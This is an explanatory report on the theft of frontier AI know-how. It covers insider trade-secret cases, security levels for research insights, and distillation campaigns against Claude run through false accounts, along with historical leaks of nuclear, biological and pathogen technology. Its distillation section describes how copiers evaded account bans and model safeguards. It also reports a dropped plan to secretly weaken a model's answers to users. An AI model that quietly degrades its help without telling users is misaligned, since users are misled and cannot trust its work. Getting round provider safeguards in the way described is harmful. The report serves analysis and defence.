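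In October the State Department also sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, as well as its investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). An American court would struggle to punish investors in Beijing. Sanctions can make those investors more careful about whom they fund, but come too late to recover anything stolen.

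### xAI's allegations

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI alleges that Li admitted stealing trade secrets about its chatbot Grok to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A month later xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets.

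Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to refile. The complaint described eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, but alleged no misconduct by OpenAI itself. The revised version focused on Li and alleged that he had disclosed secrets while OpenAI was recruiting him (Konduparty, 2026). Lin dismissed that version in June without allowing xAI to refile. She said xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

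These rulings ended only the case against OpenAI. They did not decide whether Li took anything, and xAI's allegations against him remain unproven.

Lin also warned that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability whenever they asked a candidate about past work. Such questions are a normal part of hiring, and California voids most contracts that would stop an engineer from joining a competitor. A researcher can therefore move straight to a rival with everything she has learned, provided she brings no files and doesn't reveal her old employer's secrets. Her new employer's lawyers can search her laptop for files but have no way to check what she remembers.

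A company that suspects a rival of using its secrets still has to prove it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be one of the hardest problems in such cases. A finished model carries no obvious record of which training methods produced it, and the rival may have thought of the same method independently.

### Secrets that need many readers

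A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and still let hundreds of researchers run the model. Many more people need to see a training method than need direct access to the weights, and a thief can take the method from code, a document or somebody's memory. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for the whole company rather than assigning particular defences to particular kinds of insight. Each level is matched to one of RAND's classes of attacker and builds on the level below.

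| Insight security level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Common business practice, including giving staff only the information they need |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal labels for sensitive information, separate networks, a programme to detect insider threats, checks on suppliers |
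| ISL4 and ISL5 | States | Isolated and shielded buildings, vetting to government standards, restrictions on remote work, travel and communication |

A company could protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it thought thieves were more interested in the weights. The reverse makes less sense, because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The levels depend on expert judgement and a review of the literature, and nobody has tested whether a company at ISL3 would stop an insider.

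Some secrets leak through the product. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, its rivals know that the approach works, even if they don't know how the company trained the model. No protection can prevent this while the product is on sale.

### What one insight saves

Better methods reduce the computation, or compute, needed to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If an insight is worth *m* months of this progress, it reduces the compute needed for a training run from *C* to *C* × 2^(−*m*/8).

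If a developer plans to spend $200 million on compute for a training run, a stolen insight that halves the compute needed saves $100 million, or lets the developer train a model with twice the effective compute for the same money. An insight worth two months of progress saves about 16 per cent, or $32 million. The developer can save again on later runs, until it would have found the method itself or a better one replaces it.

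How much time a developer gains from stolen know-how depends on its supply of chips. According to the same RAND study, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while methods have improved about threefold. A developer that keeps up with both trends multiplies its effective compute by 15 each year, doubling it roughly every three months, so a stolen method that halves the compute needed saves it about three months. A developer that cannot get more chips, perhaps because of US export controls, would need about eight months to make the same gain through better methods alone. Stolen know-how therefore helps most when a developer is short of chips but already has enough to use it.

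The Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that good methods can partly make up for a lack of chips. Public reports suggest that it trained models competitive with leading American ones on about a tenth of the compute, partly through its own innovations. But the $5.6 million it reported for one model covered only the final training run, and analysts estimate that it has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

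The eight-month figure combines the work of a whole field over 11 years, much of it published, so a single secret worth a full halving would be exceptional. Cheap techniques may matter more to small groups. Someone who learns a better way to fine-tune a finished model, or to connect it to tools, can apply it to an open-weight model without paying for a large training run.

### Fewer people, smaller secrets

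The simplest defence against insider theft is to give fewer people access. If each person with access independently has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing something in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 39 per cent with 500 people and about 5 per cent with 50. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but for any small risk per person, cutting the number of people cuts the total risk substantially.

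Separating projects limits how much each person can take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and treat it as the central principle for protecting insights. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it schedules the training, while only a few people know both. If Google had limited each engineer to the documents for his current task, Ding would have had less to copy. The indictment says that Google did restrict the stolen secrets to staff whose work related to them, but this is hard to reconcile with the defence's claim that many of the documents had 160,000 readers. Under either account, Ding still had access to a great deal.

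Two-person approval prevents anyone from taking a sensitive step alone. For example, an engineer who wants to copy a set of weights needs a colleague to examine and approve the request. This suits rare actions but would be impractical for reading documents, which researchers do all day. It also works only if the colleague is willing to refuse. The person who scanned Ding's badge was doing him a favour and presumably had no reason to suspect him. A busy engineer might approve a friend's request for the same reason.

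Vetting before hiring can reveal debts, false qualifications or undeclared ties to a foreign government. It would probably have missed Ding, whose uploads began three years after he joined. Monitoring can catch people who change after they are hired, such as an employee who starts copying documents unrelated to his work. Google already had automated tools and analysts looking for suspicious activity, but they missed the first year of uploads. Better monitoring could have detected the unusual volume of uploads, but no software can detect what an employee reveals in private conversation.

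### The price of suspicion

RAND expects these measures to be a light burden at the two lowest levels and workable in a normal company at the third. At the top two, they would change how researchers live and work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because protecting what people know requires restricting their daily work. A team that cannot see another team's failed experiments will repeat some of them. Safety researchers also need to know how a model was trained, so withholding that information from them could make the model more dangerous, even though it would also make the model harder to steal.

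Monitoring also produces many false alarms, because thieves are rare. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing, and a system flags 80 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag four thieves and about 50 innocent people. If managers treat all 54 as suspects, honest staff will avoid anything that looks odd, including working late or reading outside their field. Some will leave for a rival with fewer rules and take their knowledge with them.

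Suspicion is likely to fall hardest on foreign-born staff, and many researchers at American AI companies were born in China. A state has more leverage over someone whose parents live there, so a company has some reason to ask about such ties. But bias can enter at every stage. Judge Chhabria said at a hearing in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Vetting to US government standards could exclude many researchers, since security clearances are normally open only to US citizens.

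A company can watch for suspicious conduct without singling out a nationality. Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files, took an undeclared post at another company and pitched his own startup at a public event. Any of these would have justified an investigation, regardless of where he was born. Rules about birthplace would not have caught Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer born in Wisconsin who spied for the Soviet Union. Staff who feel that their employer distrusts them also have less reason to report an approach from a foreign intelligence service, and their reports are often the company's best chance of learning about one.

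### Leakers and whistleblowers

Strict secrecy can also help a company hide its mistakes. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only because insiders talked to a reporter. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher who had warned its board about weak security, over an alleged leak of other information. He told The New York Times that the firing was politically motivated, while OpenAI said his security concerns were not the reason. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety, according to a headline that Konduparty links to.

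Since 2016, US trade-secret law has protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect someone who posts the same document online. But developing a dangerous model may not be illegal, so an engineer who reports one may not be protected. California narrowed this gap in 2025 with SB 53, which bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. It mainly covers staff whose job is to manage such risks, so an engineer on another team may not be covered.

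Companies can go further than the law requires. They can name an outside body to receive reports and prevent managers from seeing who has contacted it. Otherwise, logs used to detect theft would also expose whistleblowers. Companies can also tell staff in advance what they may hand over. A report about a dangerous model may need test results and internal messages, but rarely the weights or training code. Such limits would make it harder for a thief to pose as a whistleblower. Ding gave a different justification, saying that he had uploaded Google's files as evidence of his own work.

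## Can a model be copied through its public interface?

Ding needed a job at Google to read its documents, but a rival can learn from a finished model without an insider, because the developer sells the model's answers to the public. Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities, but the student's developer doesn't get the teacher's weights.

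### From answers to abilities

The student's developer first picks an ability to copy and writes prompts that call for it, such as thousands of programming problems. It sends these to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example programs that don't run. It then trains the student to produce the same text. At each point in a saved answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

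loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position *t* and *p* is the probability the student gave it. The better the student predicts the teacher's words, the lower the loss. Finally, the developer tests the student on new problems and compares its score with the score before training.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes training a student model on a teacher's text from training that also uses the teacher's internal probabilities. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8 per cent, the student can learn both figures, not just the word the teacher wrote. A company can do this with its own models, but a customer who sees only text cannot. Text can still transfer a good deal of the teacher's ability, especially if it includes the teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek, for example,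 trained small Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its own R1 model.

Distillation is a normal and usually lawful technique. Helen Toner, head of a Georgetown University research centre and a former OpenAI board member, told US senators in April that Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition. She said Google also makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academics often distil commercial models too, and most people in the field accept this as long as the result doesn't compete with the original.

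No number of answers would reveal the teacher's exact weights, because many different sets of weights give the same answers. The student also keeps its own architecture and earlier training, and it learns only from the questions the copier asks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. Toner concluded that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but cannot be used to steal an entire model.

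### The accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of getting access through resellers with networks of false accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. In June, it told senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 accounts for almost 29 million exchanges since April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger figures.

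| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
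| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Some of the growth since February may come from better detection. An exchange is also a small unit, since an agent working on one programming task can send dozens of requests.

Some of this traffic began as customer requests rather than as an attempt to train a model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. It saved at least some of them for training. One customer unknowingly sent an American company surveillance data about someone he was tracking. Anthropic believes he was probably connected to China's armed forces.

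The US government has made similar accusations. In an April memo, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies traced the campaigns to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was likely aware of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory also lists the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

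The agencies put the total at billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok together. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would come to 151 billion tokens if they averaged only 1,000 each. The agencies may have used "billions" loosely, or may have counted only part of the activity.

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's government answered the September advisory within two days. The foreign ministry dismissed it as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures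 if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Its statement, as given in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), defends distillation in general but does not address the false accounts.

Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot verify most of this. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts, which makes the general account credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data.

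People often cite weaker evidence of copying, such as a Chinese model that says it is Claude. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes tests of base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Most of them tended to identify themselves as GPT, presumably because their training data contained so much text by and about GPT models. A model can therefore give a false name without having been distilled from the model it names.

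### How much a student gains

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions, but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves the student model, the one trained on another model's outputs. The gain depends on the ability being copied, the student's design and its developer's skill.

The benefit of training on another model's answers also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Suppose a student model's score on a coding test rises from 40 to 60 after training on Claude's answers, but would have risen to 55 with answers from an open-weight model. Access to Claude then added 5 points, not 20. Outsiders can see at most the final score of 60.

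Anthropic reported in September that, in its own experiments, distillation could bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and work as an agent, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gave no scores. It also found that a student model could become more capable in biology or hacking even when the answers it was trained on had little to do with either, because general reasoning carries over. According to rud.is, the August Risk Report describes the method, in which researchers trained base models on transcripts of Claude's actual use and tested them on coding, hacking and biology. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement on such tests.

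These experiments are good evidence that the transcripts can transfer ability, but weaker evidence of how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions or use tools, so it can learn a lot from almost any good examples, while a company that already has a strong model has less to gain. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer because it supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, not on a way to do without the chips.

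Nathan Lambert, who studies how developers train models after the first stage, thinks the benefit of distillation is real but shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says most of the benefit comes during supervised fine-tuning, an early step in which a model imitates example answers. Distillation helps most when a developer moves into a field where it has little experience, such as a set of hard physics problems on which American models are far ahead. After this step, developers go through a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. As they have put more effort into reinforcement learning, imitation has contributed less to the final result.

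Lambert also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Two leading open projects had trouble improving their student models by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller teacher sometimes worked better. If open-weight teachers are good enough, a Chinese developer may not need Claude.

Anthropic agrees with Lambert on the main point, since it says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into data for supervised fine-tuning of its Qwen models. But Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's use of Claude in reinforcement learning partly because it involved very few samples. That fits the 150,000 exchanges reported in February better than the 12.1 million reported in September, although Anthropic did not say how many of the 12.1 million were used for reinforcement learning.

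The companies' behaviour suggests that they value the newest models. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. This effort suggests only that the companies expected the benefit to exceed the cost, which can be very low when they use stolen payment cards and keys. Not all of the benefit came from distillation, since Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own research, for example to help build training environments and study model architectures.

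Toner's judgement seems the most reasonable. She thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but doubts that distillation is the main reason they keep up, because their researchers are also inventive. The White House memo, as quoted by ASIS International, claimed only that distilled products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". A distilled model can match the original on the kinds of question it trained on and still fall well short on others.

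### Defences and their cost to honest users

A single request used for distillation looks like any other request, so developers look for patterns across accounts. In a distillation campaign, the same narrow kind of prompt arrives tens of thousands of times from accounts that share payment methods or act in coordination. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can block them together, and it shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies. It can also require users to prove their identity.

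These measures have slowed some campaigns but not ended them. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. Just Security describes such defences as triage, because a company that loses its accounts suffers no lasting penalty. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US government's plan will frighten Chinese developers.

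Another defence makes Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began using a smaller model to shorten the comments Claude writes between steps of a task. In the company's tests, these changes clearly reduced what a student model learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The Risk Report, as quoted by rud.is, calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

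Google made a similar change. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is why Gemini quickly went from showing its reasoning to hiding it. Researchers who had built on that reasoning lost access to it. Hiding the reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise, because a programmer who sees only a summary may not notice that the agent misunderstood the task ten steps earlier.

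Fable 5 also hands suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, as it does with some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. According to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026), these safeguards together affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But people who work in the affected fields will run into them far more often. Anthropic admitted at launch that harmless requests sometimes set them off.

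Users can at least see when this happens. Anthropic had also planned to weaken Fable 5's help with developing frontier models without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. An honest researcher could have received worse answers and blamed her own experiment. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

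Strong defences at one developer can also shift copying attempts to others. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Identity checks and shared warnings across the industry would help more than strong defences on a single product, but they would make it harder for a small foreign startup to become a customer.

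### Theft, espionage or breach of contract?

Google distils its own models, so distillation is not always theft. Anthropic uses a narrower term, "distillation attack", for the systematic and unauthorised collection of a model's answers to train another model, by getting around controls such as regional limits. This definition, quoted by thezvi, covers most of the conduct Anthropic alleges, but less clearly covers that of SenseTime, another Chinese company, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from data vendors.

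The alleged campaigns are best described as unauthorised access followed by training that the developer had forbidden. Using the model's answers to build a competing model breaks the terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Opening accounts with stolen cards or keys is fraud, and the owners of those cards and keys are victims of ordinary theft.

It is less certain whether distillation counts as trade secret theft. Developers sell their models' answers to the public, so it is hard to argue that each answer is secret. Toner suggests that trade secret law might apply if distillation let a company recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security considers the question new and unsettled, and thinks charges of unauthorised computer access may fit better. One expert it cites asked Congress to criminalise intentional distillation that breaches a developer's terms, which suggests that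 existing law does not clearly do so. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that export controls don't cover distillation.

Calling the campaigns "espionage" is an even stronger claim, because US prosecutors would also have to prove that the thief knowingly acted for a foreign government's benefit. They failed to prove this in Ding's case. The agencies' belief that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns would not be enough to prove it.

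Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text and images taken from the internet, often without permission. This weakens their complaint that others learned from their output, but it does not excuse the use of false identities or stolen cards.

Stealing the weights is a different act, both in law and in its effects:

| | Taking the weights | Distilling through false accounts |
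|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The complete model | A different model that is better at some tasks |
| Computing power needed | Enough to run the model | Enough to train and run the student |
| Refusal training | Comes with the file until someone removes it | Carries over only if the student learns it from the collected answers |
| Chance of discovery | The developer may never know | Requests usually leave records with the developer or its cloud partners |
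| What the developer can still do | Almost nothing | Close the accounts and change the product |
| Main legal claim in the US | Theft of trade secrets | Breach of contract, and fraud where identities or payments are false |

A company that distils Claude also has to collect new answers from each new model, which may have abilities that the old answers don't reflect. Each round of collection gives Anthropic another chance to notice. Someone who has stolen a model's weights can distil it without giving Anthropic that chance.

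## What do leaks of nuclear, biological and cyber technology show?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, so the best evidence of what might happen after such a theft comes from other technologies. Governments and companies have lost control of nuclear bomb designs, dangerous germs and hacking tools, and historians and investigators have had time to trace the consequences. These cases differ mainly in how much work remained for whoever obtained the technology. A country with a stolen bomb design still had to build the industry to produce a bomb, while a stolen hacking tool could be used immediately.

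### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs worked on Britain's atomic research and, from 1944, at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He later confessed to spying for the Soviet Union since 1942, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. In June 1945, a month before the United States tested its plutonium bomb, he gave his courier a detailed description of it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949.

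Most estimates of the time Klaus Fuchs saved the Soviet bomb project fall between six months and two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives that range, and the Nuclear Museum gives one to two years. According to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, told an interviewer that the spies had saved one or two years at most. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative estimate. But the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together, which would leave less for Fuchs alone.

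Nobody can measure the time saved directly, because it depends on when the Soviet Union would have succeeded without him. Some of the witnesses also had reputations to defend. In the 1990s former intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the Soviet success, and the scientists angrily published the secret record to show how much they had done themselves. The scientists accepted that the spies had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but said they still had to answer many questions on their own. In 1946 American intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The Soviet Union succeeded slightly earlier, which fits a saving of a year or two, though the estimate was partly a guess.

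Frank Close, a biographer of Fuchs, judged that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. The information may still have saved fairly little time. The Soviet Union had the design for four years before it had a bomb, and spent much of that time finding uranium, building reactors and extracting plutonium. Its first production reactor started up only in June 1948. Flerov likewise said that the explosives, reactors and plutonium all had to be made domestically.

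The historian David Holloway reports in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that a Soviet team searching occupied Germany in 1945 found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, later said that the find had saved about a year. By his estimate, this raw material saved about as much time as the most damaging spy of the period did.

A head start can matter a great deal if a crisis falls within it, so History Today may be too quick to dismiss two years as insignificant in a confrontation that lasted for decades. The Korean War began ten months after the Soviet test, and some historians think the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion of the South.

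Fuchs's employers discovered his spying too late to protect the design. In August 1949, the same month as the Soviet test, American codebreakers linked him to documents that Soviet agents had sent from New York in 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. He confessed the following January and received 14 years in prison, the maximum sentence.

### A. Q. Khan and his customers

One country's experience is weak evidence that industry determines how quickly a country can use leaked designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan gave similar designs to several countries, so comparing those countries is a better test.

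Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind that bombs need. A gas centrifuge raises this share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outwards. A plant needs thousands of linked centrifuges. Khan's employer had him translate centrifuge documents. He copied them and the names of the parts suppliers, and left for Pakistan in December 1975.

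Pakistan enriched its first small amount of uranium in 1978 and could probably have built a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan left the Netherlands. By then it had spent heavily on special steel, precision parts and electrical equipment, much of it from European companies. It tested its first bombs in 1998.

Iran bought designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987. In 2006, 19 years later, it announced that it had enriched uranium in a linked set of centrifuges. Libya started buying in 1997 and also acquired a bomb design. When it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it had a few assembled centrifuges and many parts still in crates, but had enriched no uranium.

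The three countries started with related designs but got very different results. Politics explains some of the difference, since Iran's leaders slowed the work at times and Western governments intercepted shipments. But interceptions could delay only buyers who depended on imported parts. Skilled workers and precise manufacturing were scarce in all three countries, and Pakistan, which did the most to acquire both, got furthest.

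Khan's case also differs from Fuchs's in that the designs kept spreading. The Dutch security service suspected Khan by 1975, but once he was in Pakistan the Netherlands could not stop him from copying the drawings for other countries. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. American and British intelligence broke up his network only in 2003, after it had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

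### SARS in the laboratory

An infectious disease can spread without any industry to support it. SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people before health officials stopped the epidemic in July 2003. Over the next nine months the virus infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

In Singapore in September 2003, a graduate student studying West Nile virus caught SARS. An official review found that the laboratory had poor safety procedures and that SARS had contaminated his samples. In Taipei that December, a researcher at a military institute caught SARS after cleaning up spilled waste without proper protection. Neither man infected anyone else, although the Taipei researcher flew to a conference in Singapore after the accident.

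In the third accident, the virus did spread to other people. In the spring of 2004, two researchers at China's national virology institute in Beijing fell ill, although neither was supposed to have worked with live SARS virus. Investigators blamed a batch of virus that staff had treated with chemicals and taken into an ordinary laboratory, believing it was dead. Nobody had properly checked that the treatment worked. One of the researchers infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people, bringing the total to nine cases.

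In both Singapore and Beijing, containment was weaker than planned, and people caught a virus they did not know they were handling. Better gloves and masks for SARS work would not have protected a student who thought he was studying West Nile. Anthropic and its partner made the same kind of mistake in 2026, when they ran hacking tests in environments they wrongly believed to be offline.

Officials ended the Beijing outbreak by isolating patients and tracing everyone they had met. This works against SARS because patients mostly spread it after they become visibly ill. It would work much less well against influenza, which people often pass on before they know they have it.

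### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

An early response also requires someone to admit what happened. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Alibek heard this from colleagues, and the Russian government has never published an investigation that could confirm it.

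The Soviet government blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. The KGB took away the hospital records, though two local pathologists hid tissue samples from the victims. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city early on, but some respected outside scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them was the biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the study that disproved it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

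*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) used interviews with families to map where the victims had been in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the laboratory for about four kilometres. Farm animals had died further out along the same line, which matched the wind direction on 2 April. The paper estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

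Outsiders therefore took 15 years to establish the cause of dozens of deaths in a large city. The people who knew the cause had strong reasons to hide it and controlled the records. A company that loses a model's weights would be in a similar position, and outsiders would not have sick patients as evidence of the theft. The outbreak was brief because anthrax very rarely spreads between people.

### The influenza of 1977

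In 1977 a type of influenza that had disappeared 20 years earlier came back. Doctors first found this H1N1 virus in north-east China in May and then in the Soviet Union, and it soon spread around the world. It mostly caused mild illness in people too young to have been exposed to it before. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a paper on how to recognise outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents, notes that estimates of the death toll vary widely and that most of those who died were older people.

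The virus was almost identical to strains from 1950. Influenza viruses change as they spread, so one that had been circulating for 27 years would have looked very different. According to *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?*, it had probably spent those years in a laboratory freezer.

Scientists disagree about how the virus got out. The paper on laboratory-origin outbreaks treats an accidental release during laboratory work as established. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* allows for either a laboratory accident or an escape from a trial of a live vaccine, which contains a weakened virus that can still multiply. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* notes that nobody has confirmed either theory.

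Two facts favour the vaccine theory. Many samples from 1977 grew poorly at higher temperatures, a property that vaccine researchers give to weakened viruses. Some researchers were also planning live H1N1 vaccines at the time, after an outbreak of swine flu in New Jersey. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that in April 1976, about a year before the new epidemic began, experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) urged extreme caution about such vaccines because the virus might spread.

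There is strong evidence that the 1977 virus came out of storage, but much weaker evidence about how. Researchers may have released it themselves by giving volunteers a vaccine that was not weak enough, in which case better locks and filters would not have prevented the release. The 1977 case is therefore not a proven failure of laboratory containment.

A similar scare in 2005 ended better. Someone included H2N2, the type of influenza that caused the 1957 pandemic, in test samples sent to laboratories in 18 countries. Few people born after 1968 had any immunity to it. After learning of the error, the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control told the laboratories to destroy the samples. They could do this because the supplier had a list of recipients and nobody had yet caught the virus.

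### How a small yearly risk adds up

Small risks add up across laboratories and years just as they do across repeated hacking attempts. If *p* is the chance of an accident in one laboratory in one year, the chance of at least one accident in *n* laboratory-years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated *p* in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They used records from American laboratories that worked with tightly regulated germs at the second-highest safety level. The laboratories had reported four staff infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, which makes *p* at least 0.2 per cent. With only four infections, chance could have shifted the result considerably, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.5 per cent.

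| Laboratory-years | *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0.2% | *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 100 (ten laboratories for ten years) | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 86% | 99% |

For ten laboratories over ten years, the risk of an accident could be remote or serious, depending on which value of *p* is correct. Over 1,000 laboratory-years, even the lowest figure for *p* gives a substantial chance of an accident.

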